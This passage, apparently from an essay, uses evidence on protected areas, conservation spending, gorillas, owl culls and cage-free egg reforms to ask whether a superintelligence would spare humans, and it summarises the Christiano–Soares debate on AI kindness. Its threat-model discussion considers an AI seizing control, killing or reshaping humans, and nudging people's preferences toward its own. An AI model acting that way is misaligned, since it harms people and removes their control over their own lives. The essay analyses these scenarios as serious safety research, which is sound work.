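| Feature of the land | Countries where it made protection more likely | Countries where it made protection less likely |
|---|---|---|
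| Farther from roads | 108 | 26 |
| Steeper | 107 | 25 |
| Farther from cities | 107 | 33 |
| Higher | 88 | 52 |
| Worse for farming | 76 | 56 |

The table counts only countries where the link was statistically significant. The overall tendency to protect poor farmland could have been due to chance, but the other four tendencies were too strong for chance to explain. The most strictly protected areas were on even higher, steeper and more remote land than other protected areas. US wildlife refuges are one exception, as they tend to be on low, productive land because they are meant to protect breeding birds.

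This pattern makes parks look more effective than they are, because some of the land they protect would not have been cleared anyway. In a second paper, *Global protected area impacts* (2010), Joppa and Pfaff compared protected land with similar unprotected land. Protection still reduced clearing in about three-quarters of the countries, but in about four-fifths of them, comparing similar land cut the estimated benefit by at least half.

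*Opportunities drive the global distribution of protected areas*, a later study, also describes a bias toward unproductive or isolated land. Venter and colleagues (2018) found that governments still avoided good farmland when they created protected areas between 2004 and 2014. For the same cost, those areas could have covered about 30 times as many additional threatened vertebrate species. The latest figures suggest the mismatch remains, since UA.News reports that only 14% of threatened species have adequate habitat protection.

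Choosing cheap land lets a small budget protect a larger area, so it isn't necessarily cynical. But it means that the 18.7% overstates how much people have given up for wildlife. It is also a poor precedent for humans, most of whom live on low, fertile land near roads and cities. An AI that protected only the land it needed least might not protect the places where people live.

### How well conservation works, and what people spend on it

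Conservation usually helps. Langhammer and colleagues (2024), in *The positive impact of conservation action*, pooled 186 studies containing 665 trials that compared conservation with doing nothing. In about two-thirds of the trials, conservation improved the state of nature or slowed its decline. In roughly one in five, its targets did worse than they would have without it. For instance, seahorses became scarcer in some protected Australian waters because their predators recovered. The true success rate may be somewhat lower, since people are more likely to study and publish projects that worked.

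The global results are much worse, mainly because people do far too little conservation. *COP17* (Dwyer, 2026) summarises a United Nations review of progress toward the 2030 targets. On the review's key indicators, the world was 25% of the way to conserving 30% of land and sea, and 0% of the way to halting human-caused extinctions.

OECD's *An overview of global biodiversity finance* (2026) estimates that public and private spending on conservation was $74.9 to $92.4 billion a year from 2023 to 2025, as reported in WAM's *Biodiversity finance reached USD 92.4 billion in 2025* (2026). IISD's *UNEP Report Calls for Increase in NbS Investment to Meet Global Goals* equates $571 billion with 0.5% of the world's gross domestic product, which implies a world output of about $114 trillion. Conservation spending is therefore about 0.07% to 0.08% of world output.

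| Yearly flow of money | Amount | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on conservation | $75–92 billion | 0.07–0.08% |
| Government subsidies that harm nature | $2.1–2.7 trillion | 1.8–2.4% |
| All finance for activities that harm nature | $7.3 trillion | 6.4% |

People spend about 7 or 8 cents of every $100 on conservation. The true figure is probably higher, because the largest part of the estimate, domestic government spending, covers only 104 countries, which produce 61% of world output (Lytvynova 2026, a Ukrainian summary). If the missing countries spent at the same rate, the total would be 9 to 12 cents.

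The subsidy figure comes from Conservation International, an environmental group. The $7.3 trillion figure comes from the UN Environment Programme and includes private investment. Estimates differ because people disagree about what counts as harmful. But Agência Brasil's *Proteção da biodiversidade mundial demanda mais US$1,3 trilhão por ano* (2026) reports that three other conservation organisations found a similar imbalance, with $30 spent on destroying nature for every $1 spent on protecting it.

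Most of this harm is a side effect. In *Nations spend trillions harming nature by accident. Can they stop?* (McCarry, 2026), a policy expert at Conservation International says that governments don't set out to damage nature. They want cheap food and steady jobs, so they subsidise fertiliser that washes into rivers and fishing fleets that catch too much. They also find it easier to add incentives that help nature than to cut subsidies that damage it. *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2026) reports that many countries have set targets for helpful incentives, but far fewer have committed to the cuts.

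Running the world's protected areas properly would be cheap by comparison. UA.News reports that people spend about $24 billion a year on them and would need to spend $100 to $180 billion, at most 0.16% of world output. Stopping biodiversity loss altogether would cost much more. The three organisations put the shortfall at $1.317 trillion a year, or about 1.2% of output. At the UN's nature summit in October 2026, governments and other funders announced nearly $2 billion in new money, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

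A superintelligence's economy could be so large that spending 0.08% of its output on humans might keep everyone in comfort. How much an AI would care about humans is a separate question. The other two rows of the table are a more worrying precedent, because they show that people who sincerely like nature still spend far more on things that damage it. Similarly, an AI that was generous to humans could do more harm through its other projects than its generosity could repair.

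### Mountain gorillas

Gorillas are a good test of conservation because Russell used them to illustrate what humans have to fear from a superintelligence, and because people have worked unusually hard to save one kind, the mountain gorilla. Mountain gorillas live in two small areas of forest. One is on the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet, and the other is mostly in Uganda's Bwindi national park.

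The Virunga gorilla population fell from about 450 around 1960 to about 250 in 1981. Poachers killed some, and others died in snares set for antelope. In the late 1960s, Rwanda also cleared a large part of its gorilla park to grow pyrethrum, a flower used in insecticide.

From the late 1970s, conservationists and Rwandan officials strengthened patrols against poachers and began bringing tourists to see the gorillas. Trackers got some gorilla groups used to people and then followed them every day, removing snares as they went. Vets began treating wild gorillas that had life-threatening conditions or injuries caused by people.

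*Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins et al., 2011) compared gorilla groups that received daily attention with groups that had only the park's ordinary protection. Between 1967 and 2008, the groups with daily attention grew by about 4% a year, while the others shrank slightly. Veterinary treatment may explain up to 40% of the difference. The groups weren't randomly assigned, so some of the difference could reflect where they lived, but it is too large to dismiss. Ordinary park protection was apparently not enough for the gorillas to recover.

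Surveys in 2015–16 and 2018 found 604 mountain gorillas in the Virungas and 459 in and around Bwindi, or 1,063 in total. In 2018, the IUCN reclassified them from "critically endangered" to "endangered".

Many people value these gorillas for their own sake, but money also helps protect them. Rwanda charges most foreign visitors $1,500 for an hour with a group, and shares a tenth of its park revenue with nearby communities. That income stopped when COVID-19 closed the parks in 2020. That June, a hunter looking for smaller animals in Bwindi killed Rafiki, the leader of a well-known group. Human wars and crimes that have little to do with the gorillas also endanger them. In 2007, gunmen shot several gorillas on the Congolese side of the Virungas, apparently because rangers were interfering with an illegal charcoal trade. More than 200 rangers have died protecting the Congolese park.

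The gorilla problem was about supremacy and autonomy, so the recovery doesn't refute it. Mountain gorillas choose their own food, nests and mates, so they are much freer than zoo animals. But farms surround their forests, and people decide whether those forests grow or shrink. Human goodwill has made the gorillas safer and more numerous, but like the dogs in American shelters, they couldn't stop people from withdrawing it.

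Other gorillas have done worse. Grauer's gorillas, which live at lower altitudes in eastern Congo, numbered about 17,000 in the mid-1990s. Armed groups and miners hunted them for food during years of war, and recent estimates range from about 4,000 to 7,000. Only about 300 Cross River gorillas remain, in the hills between Nigeria and Cameroon. Western lowland gorillas are far more numerous, with about 360,000 in 2013, but hunting and Ebola were reducing their numbers by about 2.7% a year, a rate that would halve the population in roughly 25 years.

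Mountain gorillas make up well under 1% of all gorillas and are the only kind known to be increasing. They live in a few places that tourists can reach, and there are so few that people know many of them by name. Western lowland gorillas are no less intelligent or appealing, but most live outside protected areas, in forests where daily care would be very expensive. A superintelligence might not have this problem, since it could presumably attend to eight billion people at once if it wanted to.

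### Killing one owl to save another

The northern spotted owl lives in the old forests of the American Pacific coast, and loggers have cut down much of its habitat. Its other main threat is the barred owl, a larger relative from eastern North America. Barred owls spread west during the twentieth century, probably helped by trees that settlers planted on the Great Plains. They eat a wider range of food than spotted owls and drive them out of their territories.

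In August 2024, the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to protect spotted owls by letting trained shooters kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years in Washington, Oregon and California. In an earlier experiment, spotted owl numbers held almost steady where researchers removed barred owls, but fell by about 12% a year where they didn't.

Animal-protection groups sued to stop the cull. In October 2025, the Senate voted 72 to 25 against a resolution that would have overturned the plan. But the plan only permits the killing and doesn't require anyone to carry it out or fund it, and the government had already cancelled some grants for removals in California that year. The number of owls killed could end up far below the limit.

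Like the killing of Marius, the plan puts the survival of one kind of animal ahead of the lives of individuals. Conservationists also have to decide how much of the past to restore, because humans were at least partly responsible for both the logging and the barred owl's spread.

An AI that valued the variety of human cultures could reason the same way. Large populations often crowd out the languages and customs of small ones, and the AI might decide to hold the large ones back. Many people would like small cultures to be protected, but almost nobody would accept killing people from larger ones to do it, as the barred owl plan calls for killing barred owls to protect spotted owls.

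### Would an AI edit the humans it preserved?

Conservationists mostly try to keep nature as it is, or as it recently was. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (If Anyone Builds It) that this is partly because conservationists lack the power to do anything else.

1. People who want to preserve nature also want other things, such as less suffering.
2. If they had the technology, they would change nature to suit those other wishes. They might remove mosquitoes that kill children, or at least give an anaesthetic to animals that larvae are eating alive.
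3. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would also want other things.
4. So it would probably change humans to suit itself, and humans would probably dislike the result.

There is good evidence for the second step. Most members of Kaebnick's group favoured driving the screwworm extinct, and screwworm larvae are the kind of animal Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. But some people want nature to stay wild even when animals suffer. In the winter of 1981–82, an eye infection blinded many bighorn sheep in Yellowstone, and more than half of one herd died. Park officials chose not to treat the sheep because the disease was natural. People might lose this reluctance to intervene if they could remove suffering easily and without side effects, but nobody knows how many would.

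The argument from conservation is less secure when applied to humans, because humans can say what they want. People who manage an ecosystem, which has no wishes of its own, can only consult their own values or guess at the welfare of the animals in it. An AI that cared about human wishes, as Christiano hopes one might, would have a reason to ask before it changed anything, and most people would refuse to be changed to suit it.

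Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "free people getting what they want" can mean many things. An AI might grant every wish, including the first wish for everyone to die. It might satisfy people's spite as faithfully as their kindness, or hold humanity forever to the values of the 2020s. They offer these as illustrations, but they actually guess that an AI wouldn't care about human wishes. They also think it should be possible in principle to build an AI that does what people mean, but not in a hurry or with current methods.

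Some of these examples describe an AI that follows instructions without caring much about the people who gave them. A superintelligence that cared about people could understand that someone who wishes for the end of the world during a bad week may not mean it, and that everyone else objects. In another example, which is harder to answer, an AI lets humanity grow and change but nudges people toward wanting what it prefers. If it asked them afterwards whether they were happy, they would truthfully say yes.

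Being able to speak also helps only if the stronger party listens. When Uganda made Bwindi a national park in 1991, partly to protect its gorillas, it evicted the Batwa, a people who had long lived and hunted in the forest. The Batwa could explain what they wanted, but they lost their homes anyway. UA.News reports that conservationists in Liberia hope to create a 172,000-hectare park for chimpanzees, forest elephants and pygmy hippos, while other organisations want them to wait until the surrounding communities can formalise their land rights. Those communities can appeal to courts and to the European Union, which supports the project, but people whose wishes a superintelligence ignored might have nobody else to appeal to.

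## Whether growing wealth made humans kinder to animals

Families who struggle to feed themselves can't easily give up farmland for gorillas, while rich countries can afford parks and vets. This suggests a hopeful argument about AI. People become kinder to animals once they have met their own needs, because they can then be kind without giving up much they would miss. A superintelligence could be far richer than all of humanity, so it could spare humans using only a tiny share of its resources, and it probably would.

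The historical part of this argument doesn't distinguish between attitudes, laws and outcomes. Wealth might change how much people care about animals, what governments require, or how many animals suffer and how badly. *Determinants of Animal Protection Policy* similarly separates animals' well-being from the policies meant to protect them, and notes that few researchers have systematically tested what drives the policies. People in a country can care more about animals and pass better laws but still harm more animals every year because they eat more of them.

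### The Kuznets curve

In 1955, the economist Simon Kuznets suggested that inequality rises as a poor country industrialises and falls again as it grows rich, so a graph of inequality against income looks like an upside-down U. Economists later applied the same curve to pollution. A poor country may accept dirty factories for jobs, but once it grows rich, it can pay for filters and its citizens demand them. The curve fits some pollutants fairly well, including sulphur dioxide.

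Researchers often test for such a curve with an equation of the form

harm = a + bY − cY²,

where Y is income per person. If b and c are both positive, harm peaks at an income of b/2c. The peak also has to fall within the range of incomes that countries have actually reached. Otherwise the fall in harm is only a prediction.

The evidence on whether growing wealth helps wild nature is mixed. Forests have grown back in several rich countries, but a 2013 review of 69 studies found that support for the environmental Kuznets curve, in which deforestation rises and then falls as incomes grow, had weakened in research published after about 2001. A forest can also regrow without the species that died out when people cleared it.

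Rich countries can also move the damage abroad. In 2012, Manfred Lenzen and colleagues attributed 30% of the threats to species worldwide to international trade, for example when farmers clear forest to grow coffee for export. Florence Pendrill and colleagues estimated in 2019 that countries whose forests were growing back had offset about a third of their forest gains by importing goods that caused deforestation elsewhere. Harm to farm animals can move abroad too. Britain banned narrow stalls for pregnant pigs in 1999 and then imported more pork from countries that still allowed them.

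Frank (2008), in *Is there an "animal welfare Kuznets curve"?*, proposed that harm to animals might follow the curve too. Michael Morris later found little evidence of this, except possibly for pets, according to Faunalytics' summary of his study, *Improved Animal Welfare Is Related To Income Equality*. Richer European countries did more experiments on animals, though the rise seemed to level off for cats and dogs in the richest ones. Equality was a better guide than income to how countries treated animals. Among rich countries, the more equal ones ate less meat and had stricter animal protection laws, although the link with laws did not hold across US states.

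A later analysis of a national cruelty index did find that the number of animals people slaughter and eat rises with income and then falls, with a peak between $26,000 and $42,000 per person. The part of the index that covers laws and social approval improved steadily with income. This suggests that countries start improving their laws long before they start harming fewer animals, if they ever do. Another estimate, for meat consumption in 150 countries, put the peak at about $45,000, which only three had reached. Even if these curves are real, many countries are still on the rising side, and poorer countries such as India may not follow the same path as richer ones such as Germany.

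### Attitudes to wildlife

The best evidence that wealth makes people care more about animals comes from surveys about wildlife. In *The changing sociocultural context of wildlife conservation* (2020), Michael Manfredo and colleagues distinguish people with "domination" values, who think wildlife exists mainly for humans to use, from people with "mutualism" values, who see wild animals as part of their social network and deserving of care. Mutualists make up a larger share of the population in US states with higher incomes, more education and more city dwellers, and support for killing wolves is lower in states with more mutualists.

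Values have also changed over time. *Wildlife Value Shift Due To An Unexpected Path*, the researchers' own account, reports a widespread shift from domination to mutualism between 2004 and 2018. They attribute it to modernisation, meaning the growth of wealth, education and cities, rather than to people learning that biodiversity was in trouble. People who live in cities rarely need to hunt for food or protect livestock, so they can more easily think of a wolf as a neighbour.

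If that is right, some of the new kindness depends on distance from the animals. That would help explain why the European Union weakened protection for wolves as their numbers grew, even though Europeans had not become poorer. We also can't infer much from sympathy for wolves about attitudes to chickens, which most city dwellers encounter only as meat.

### Income and meat

People eat much more meat as they escape poverty. *Is there an Animal Food Kuznets Curve, and does it matter?* (Frontuto, Felici and colleagues, 2024) describes income as a strong influence on how much animal and plant protein people eat. In China, the meat supply rose from under 5 kilograms per person in 1961 to over 60 today. It is over 100 kilograms in the United States and under 10 in India.

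Meat consumption has levelled off in some rich countries and fallen in Germany over the past decade. But the number of animals killed can rise even when people eat less meat by weight. A steer yields more than 200 kilograms of meat and a broiler chicken about two, so a country that replaces beef with chicken, perhaps for the sake of the climate, kills roughly a hundred times as many animals for the same weight of meat.

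People slaughtered roughly 8 billion land animals worldwide in 1961, or between two and three per person. In 2024 they slaughtered 87.9 billion, or about 11 per person. Most of the additional animals were chickens on factory farms. Humanity became several times richer over the same period.

### From caged to cage-free hens

Egg farming is a good test of whether rich people will pay for kindness, because moving hens out of cages is cheap and popular. Bollard and Buckland (2025), in *Crunch time for cage-free*, trace the battery cage to 1931, when a Pennsylvania metalworker named Milton Arndt found that caged hens ate less and laid more eggs than hens kept outdoors. Hens in these cages can't flap their wings. Cage-free hens can walk around, though usually inside a crowded shed.

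Far more hens are cage-free than a decade ago.

| Place | Cage-free share, about 2015 | Cage-free share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 13% | 45% |
| Europe | 44% | 62% |
| Britain | 50% | 82% |

Bollard and Buckland calculate that these changes have kept more than 300 million birds out of cages. Bollard's employer funds cage-free campaigns, but US government figures support the trend. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) estimated that the country had 148.8 million cage-free hens in mid-2026. That was about 48% of the 312 million hens laying eggs for people to eat (USDA, *Chickens and Eggs*, 2026), which left about 163 million still in cages.

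PETA's *Bit of a Shocker* (2026) disputes that this is progress, arguing that cage-free systems do surprisingly little for hens and sometimes cause more suffering. Bollard and Buckland had addressed similar doubts in 2025, citing what they considered the most thorough comparison to date, which strongly favoured cage-free systems. Hens in a crowded shed can still injure one another, so the reform improves on the cage but doesn't give them a good life.

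The extra cost of cage-free eggs is small. Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren't cage-free* (2026) reports that they cost about 19 cents more per dozen to produce. Americans buy about 94 billion eggs a year. If 52% of those come from caged hens, making them all cage-free would cost about $770 million a year, or a little over $2 per American. *Judge axes Arizona's cage-free egg rule* (Fischer, 2026) reports that Arizona's government expected a higher cost of up to 39 cents a dozen. At 39 cents, the annual cost would be between $4 and $5 per American.

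In the US, 85% of adults find cages for hens unacceptable, according to a figure cited in The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026). The Humane League campaigns against cages, so a more neutral survey might find a lower share. Even so, the gap between the 85% of adults who object to cages and the 48% of hens that live without them is large for a reform that costs so little.

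Part of the reason is how shops price eggs. Bollard and Buckland found that the cheapest cage-free eggs at Target, a large retailer, cost $1.70 more per dozen in Chicago than the cheapest caged ones, about nine times the extra cost of producing them. In Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs at the Chicago price for caged ones. Shops that sell both kinds can charge more to customers who care about the difference, while everyone else buys the cheaper eggs. A ban removes the caged option, and in this case it also removed most of the premium.

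#### Broken promises and court cases

More than 2,700 companies worldwide have promised to stop using caged eggs, most of them by 2025. By mid-2025, over 1,400 had done so, including McDonald's and Costco. Others backed out, including Walmart, which blamed its customers and suppliers. Fox News' *Fast-food chain Chick-fil-A retreats from decade-old egg pledge* reports that the chain may miss its 2026 deadline, partly because of bird flu. Ahold Delhaize, which owns Food Lion and Stop & Shop, postponed its deadline from 2025 to 2032. After activists protested at its headquarters and bought Super Bowl advertisements, the company kept the later date but agreed in March 2026 to set targets every two years and report progress annually.

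Laws have also gone in both directions. Arizona's governor delayed the state's cage-free rule by seven years, and in November 2026 a judge struck the rule down, rejecting the agriculture department's claim that it had the authority to impose one. The federal government has sued California and Michigan over their egg laws, arguing that they conflict with federal law and raise prices. A judge dismissed the California case in March 2026, according to Law & Crime's *Judge nixes Trump lawsuit against agriculture rules*. But Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*, reports that in October the judge refused to dismiss the challenge, while letting California appeal. The European Commission missed its own 2023 deadline for proposing a ban on cages, and Humane World for Animals was still pressing it to act in November 2026 (*EU delays on cage rules prolong hens’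 suffering*, 2026).

Michigan's cage-free egg law shows how a reform can become harder to undo. Michigan Public's *Federal lawsuit against Michigan's cage-free egg law thrown out by judge* (2026) quotes the head of the state's poultry association, who was "very happy" that the lawsuit had failed. Her members had spent millions of dollars converting their barns, and without the law they would have to compete with cheaper caged eggs from other states. They now have a financial reason to defend the hens' extra space, whether or not they care about hens.

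### Concern, appetite and campaigns

One explanation of this mixed record is that wealth makes people care more about animals. The wildlife surveys support this, as do the laws that improve steadily with income. Wealth also pays for charities and gives people the spare time to run them.

But wealth also raises meat consumption, and so far this has affected animals more than growing concern for them has. People buy more meat as soon as they earn more, whereas concern for chickens grows slowly and most people don't act on it when they shop. This is the best explanation of why the number of farmed animals has grown so much.

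Growing wealth doesn't explain why farmers stopped caging hens in some places and not others. The United States was already one of the richest countries in the world when its farmers put nearly all their hens in cages. Shops can still sell eggs from caged hens in New York but not in Michigan, although New York is richer. Campaigns and laws explain these differences better than income does. It is hard to say how much each contributed. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* warns that a surge in company pledges doesn't prove that campaigners caused it, because new laws may have prompted some of the pledges.

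The price of meat substitutes also matters. Masterson points out that Britain abolished slavery during the Industrial Revolution, when many manufacturers no longer depended on income from it. By the same reasoning, people might condemn factory farming once they have a cheap replacement for meat. In the American data Masterson cites, plant-based meat cost more than four times as much per pound as chicken, so most people could not yet switch to it without paying more.

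### What would people do with far more wealth?

In March 2026, users of the EA Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good, debated a more extreme version of this question. The forum's announcement, *AGI & Animals Debate Week*, gave the statement as "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals." It added the word "probably" and suggested reading that as 70%.

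Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the charity Wild Animal Initiative, put the chance at about 30%. He thought the most likely way for AI to go well for humans was for it to adopt something close to their present values. Those values already permit factory farming, and a powerful AI might make them permanent. Another participant guessed about 70% but did not think that was high enough to justify neglecting animals.

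Optimists argued that people who survived the arrival of AGI would probably have become wiser, and would have the means to end both animal farming and wild animal suffering. Sceptics answered that technology had so far been good for humans and bad for animals. They also doubted that alternatives would quickly replace meat after AGI, since companies would still have to persuade regulators, politicians and customers. Some participants thought the question was too uncertain for anyone to do better than guess.

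These estimates are personal judgements, but the disagreement weakens the argument from wealth. Humans already care somewhat about animals, yet many people who have thought hard about the question doubt that humans would treat animals well even with almost unlimited resources. There is at least as much reason to doubt that an AI would treat humans well if it cared about them no more than people care about chickens.

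### An AI that is never satisfied

Wealth makes kindness easier for people partly because their wants have limits. A second million dollars changes a person's life less than the first. An AI's goals might have no such limit. If its goal were to build as many of something as possible, the trillionth would count as much toward that goal as the first.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose an AI has resources R and spends h of them on humans. It cares about humans a little, with a strength of w, and each extra unit they receive matters less to it than the one before. If its main goal never becomes satisfied, it might maximise

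(R − h) + w ln(h).

As long as R is greater than w, the best choice is h = w. This amount does not depend on R, so an AI that became a billion times richer would spend no more on humans. Even if sparing them took only a tiny share of its wealth, it would do so only if it already cared enough about them to cover the cost.

Now suppose the AI gets less and less out of its main goal too, as people do from food. It might maximise

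ln(R − h) + w ln(h),

and the best choice becomes h = wR/(1 + w). Spending on humans now grows in proportion to wealth, so even a very weak concern would eventually pay for everything they needed. If w is zero, both AIs spend nothing.

The argument from wealth therefore works only if the AI cares at least slightly about humans and its other goals become less urgent as it grows richer. Training might produce such an AI, since many tasks can be finished and a system could have several competing goals, as people do. But nobody can yet promise that it would. An AI that treated killing humans as forbidden would be safer, because its restraint would not depend on how much it would give up by sparing them.

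The other human tendency, to consume more as wealth grows, carries over to AI much more easily. An AI with unlimited goals would put new resources into larger projects, which would need more land and energy and give off more heat.

The success of animal welfare campaigns is harder to apply to humans under a superintelligence. Bollard and Buckland say that fewer than a thousand full-time advocates worldwide got hundreds of millions of hens out of cages. Their methods worked because food companies need customers and governments need votes. Hens could not campaign for themselves, but the advocates belonged to the species that caged them, so they could buy advertisements and lobby legislators. Humans can speak for themselves, but a single superintelligence would not need their business or their votes. If there were many AIs, some might advocate for humans, provided that the others had some reason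 to listen to them.

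## Human empathy for animals and whether an AI would share it

Campaigners could win better conditions for hens partly because most people already had some sympathy for them. Humans get that sympathy from evolution and from one another. An AI would have to get it from training, so it matters which causes of human sympathy could be reproduced in training.

### Where concern for animals comes from

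Some of people's concern for animals seems to be care for babies that extends to other species. In 1943, the zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that infant features such as a large head, big low-set eyes and round cheeks make people want to look after whoever has them, whatever the species. In *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, children aged 3 to 6 found pictures of human, dog and cat faces cuter when they were edited to look more babyish than when they were edited to look less so. *Preference for Cute Infants Does Not Depend on Their Ethnicity or Species* reports a similar preference when people imagined adopting infants or donating money to them.

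*Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*, a 2024 review, describes a study in which people were keener to interact with young birds and reptiles that need parental care than with those that can fend for themselves. They also saw the dependent young as more babyish. This attraction to babyish features usually helps animals, though it also led breeders to flatten the French bulldog's face. An AI has never had infants to raise, so it would share this attraction only if it learned it from humans.

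People also feel more for animals that resemble them. For *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019) surveyed about 3,500 people online. Each person saw 22 pairs of photographs, drawn at random from 52 species that included plants and fungi. From each pair, some people chose the one whose feelings they could understand better, and others chose the one whose life they would save first. A species' score was its chance of being chosen over another species picked at random.

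Empathy scores ran from 12% to 91% and compassion scores from 8% to 79%. Both were lower for species whose last common ancestor with humans lived longer ago, but levelled off at roughly 600 million years. Beyond that point, many of the organisms have no obvious head, and people seem to find them all about equally hard to relate to. People were much less willing to save a tick than their empathy scores would predict, and more willing to save an oak.

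Miralles and colleagues think that people respond to visible resemblance, which shared ancestry only roughly predicts. That leaves some room for an AI to empathise with humans, since a system that learned from human writing might think like people even if it doesn't look like them. But it could also predict a person's fear accurately without being moved by it. The survey didn't measure how much people would give up for any of these species, because it only had them choose between two.

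Learning also affects how people value animals. Matti Wilks and colleagues (2021) asked American adults, and children aged 5 to 9, which of two sinking boats they would save. One boat carried humans and the other dogs or pigs, with 1 to 100 passengers on each. Almost all the adults would save one human over 100 animals. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), who later gave the same dilemmas to language models, report in *Speciesism in AI* that the children's preference for humans was far weaker. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* says that researchers in Poland have replicated the result, and that British children aged 9 to 11 were more likely than adults to class farm animals as pets rather than food.

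The age difference fits well with the idea that adults learned to rank humans so far above animals, but it doesn't prove it, because children also mature in other ways. Learning can also increase concern for animals. Ragusa (2025) notes in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species* that people often feel more compassion for octopuses or bees after finding out how intelligent or cooperative they are. Language models learn mostly from what adults write, so they are likely to absorb adult attitudes, including the habit of ranking other species by how much they matter.

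### How people who like animals justify eating them

Most people dislike harming animals but eat them, which psychologists call the meat paradox. *An Investigation of Meat Eating in Samples from Australia and Germany* describes four common justifications for eating meat: that it is natural, normal, necessary and nice. Some people instead deny that farm animals suffer, or avoid thinking about slaughterhouses.

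People also seem to play down the minds of animals they eat. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated two earlier experiments with 959 American meat-eaters. In one, people rated animals for mental capacities such as pain, fear and memory, and they tended to give lower ratings to the animals they were more willing to eat. That correlation alone could mean that people prefer to eat animals with simpler minds.

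The other experiment is better evidence of motivated thinking. Each person saw pictures of a cow and a lamb, with captions saying that one would go to an abattoir and the other would move to a new paddock and eat grass. Which animal got which caption was random. People credited the animal bound for slaughter with less of a mind, by about 0.3 standard deviations. The effect was small, but it came from a single sentence about an animal they would never meet.

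The meat paradox suggests that people do care about animals, since otherwise they would have no need to justify eating them, but that their concern gives way easily when they want something. An AI that cared slightly about humans and wanted their land could likewise set that concern aside, for example by deciding that human minds were too simple to count for much. It would understand human minds far better than people understand cows' minds, but that might not protect humans, since meat-eaters who discount cows' minds don't do so for lack of information.

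### The exchange between Christiano and Soares

In 2023, Christiano and Soares argued online about whether a misaligned AI would care enough about humans to spare them. Christiano used "kindness" to mean the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping existing weaker agents get what they want.

1. Humans spend more than a millionth of their resources on this kind of help.
2. Humans are the only highly capable minds anyone has observed.
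3. Such small amounts of kindness cost so little that selection barely acts against them. Whether a mind has them depends on accidents of how it formed.
4. Nobody understands those accidents well enough to be almost sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth.

Christiano was disputing only the claim that an AI would care so little about humans that it would use them for their atoms. He was answering Soares and Yudkowsky, who he thought put the chance that less than a trillionth of an AI's concern would be for humans at about 90%. A trillionth could be enough if the AI controlled the resources of many galaxies and sparing humans took few of them. He set aside AIs that are spiteful or want something incompatible with human survival. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, mostly because of rapid industrialisation and conflict.

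Soares agreed that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying human preferences in exactly the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thought "satisfying preferences" could mean too many things. An AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences, for example, would have to decide whether the baby should ever grow up.

He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guessed that people who met a young alien civilisation would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than give it what it wanted. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if he could instead spend the same $5 satisfying them in a way that eventually led the fish to learn about friendship too. Even if a stronger party sets aside a little money for a weaker one, the weaker one may not get what it wants, because the stronger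 may prefer a slightly different use of the money.

Christiano replied that if ordinary people tried to help some creatures and found that the creatures hated the help, they would try something else. He asked Soares to imagine a weaker species that could talk and was wondering whether humans were about to murder them all. He thought it would be odd for one of them to predict that humans would impose something as bad as murder if they had no reason to kill them and slightly wanted to be nice. He argued that respecting someone's preferences usually includes leaving them some control over their own life, which doesn't require a complete theory of what they would want if they were wiser.

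Soares answered that the damage might come through steps the creatures accepted. People with inconsistent preferences could agree to each change and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start, much as a teenager with enough power might commit permanently to a foolish philosophy. By the end, he had moved somewhat toward the view that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them rather than kill them. He thought this might deserve a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 but hadn't settled on a number.

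Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, expected that an AI that thought long enough about its values would stop giving special weight to the minds that happen to exist, and would prefer to create others that it liked more. He thought he might well come to the same view himself. Christiano doubted that humans would give up 99% of their kindness to existing creatures if they had time to reflect. Another participant added that an AI with some kindness would avoid any reflection that it expected to end in something horrifying, but this helps only if the AI can predict where its reflection will lead.

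### How much one kind species can show

Christiano's first premise holds up reasonably well. Humans spend about 0.07% of world output on conservation, which is 700 times the one-millionth share in his premise. Much of that protects scenery or clean water, but if even 1/700 of it went toward what animals themselves want, humans would pass his test. People spend far more on things that harm nature, but that doesn't refute the premise, because he asked only whether a capable mind would make a trivial effort for the weak.

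Soares's doubt is harder to settle, because humans have rarely had the power to reshape wild animals as they please. They had that power over dogs and used it, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to edit wild nature too once they can.

The next difficulty is that humans are a single case. The existence of one species capable of kindness shows that kindness is possible and makes it harder to believe that only one in a trillion minds would be kind, but it can't show whether the true share is nearer 90% or 1%. Soares summed up Christiano's reasoning as starting from around 50% and allowing special facts about humans to lower that to perhaps 10%, but not to 0.1%. The starting figure mostly reflects a lack of evidence.

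Critics might call this a case of the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, in which someone shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. For example, humans might expect other minds to like art, when they picked art only because humans like it. Christiano replied that kindness is different, because any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI will be kind. He is right that people would ask this even if humans were not kind. But humans also judge their own kindness by human standards, and fish might judge it differently.

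According to Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to many contingent facts. Early humans traded favours, lived among allies, used empathy to predict one another and acquired religions that told them to be good. Yudkowsky infers that machines are very unlikely to end up kind, because they would not develop in the same way. Christiano draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that if ten unrelated facts each made humans a little kinder, kindness must have many possible causes, and other minds will probably have some causes of their own.

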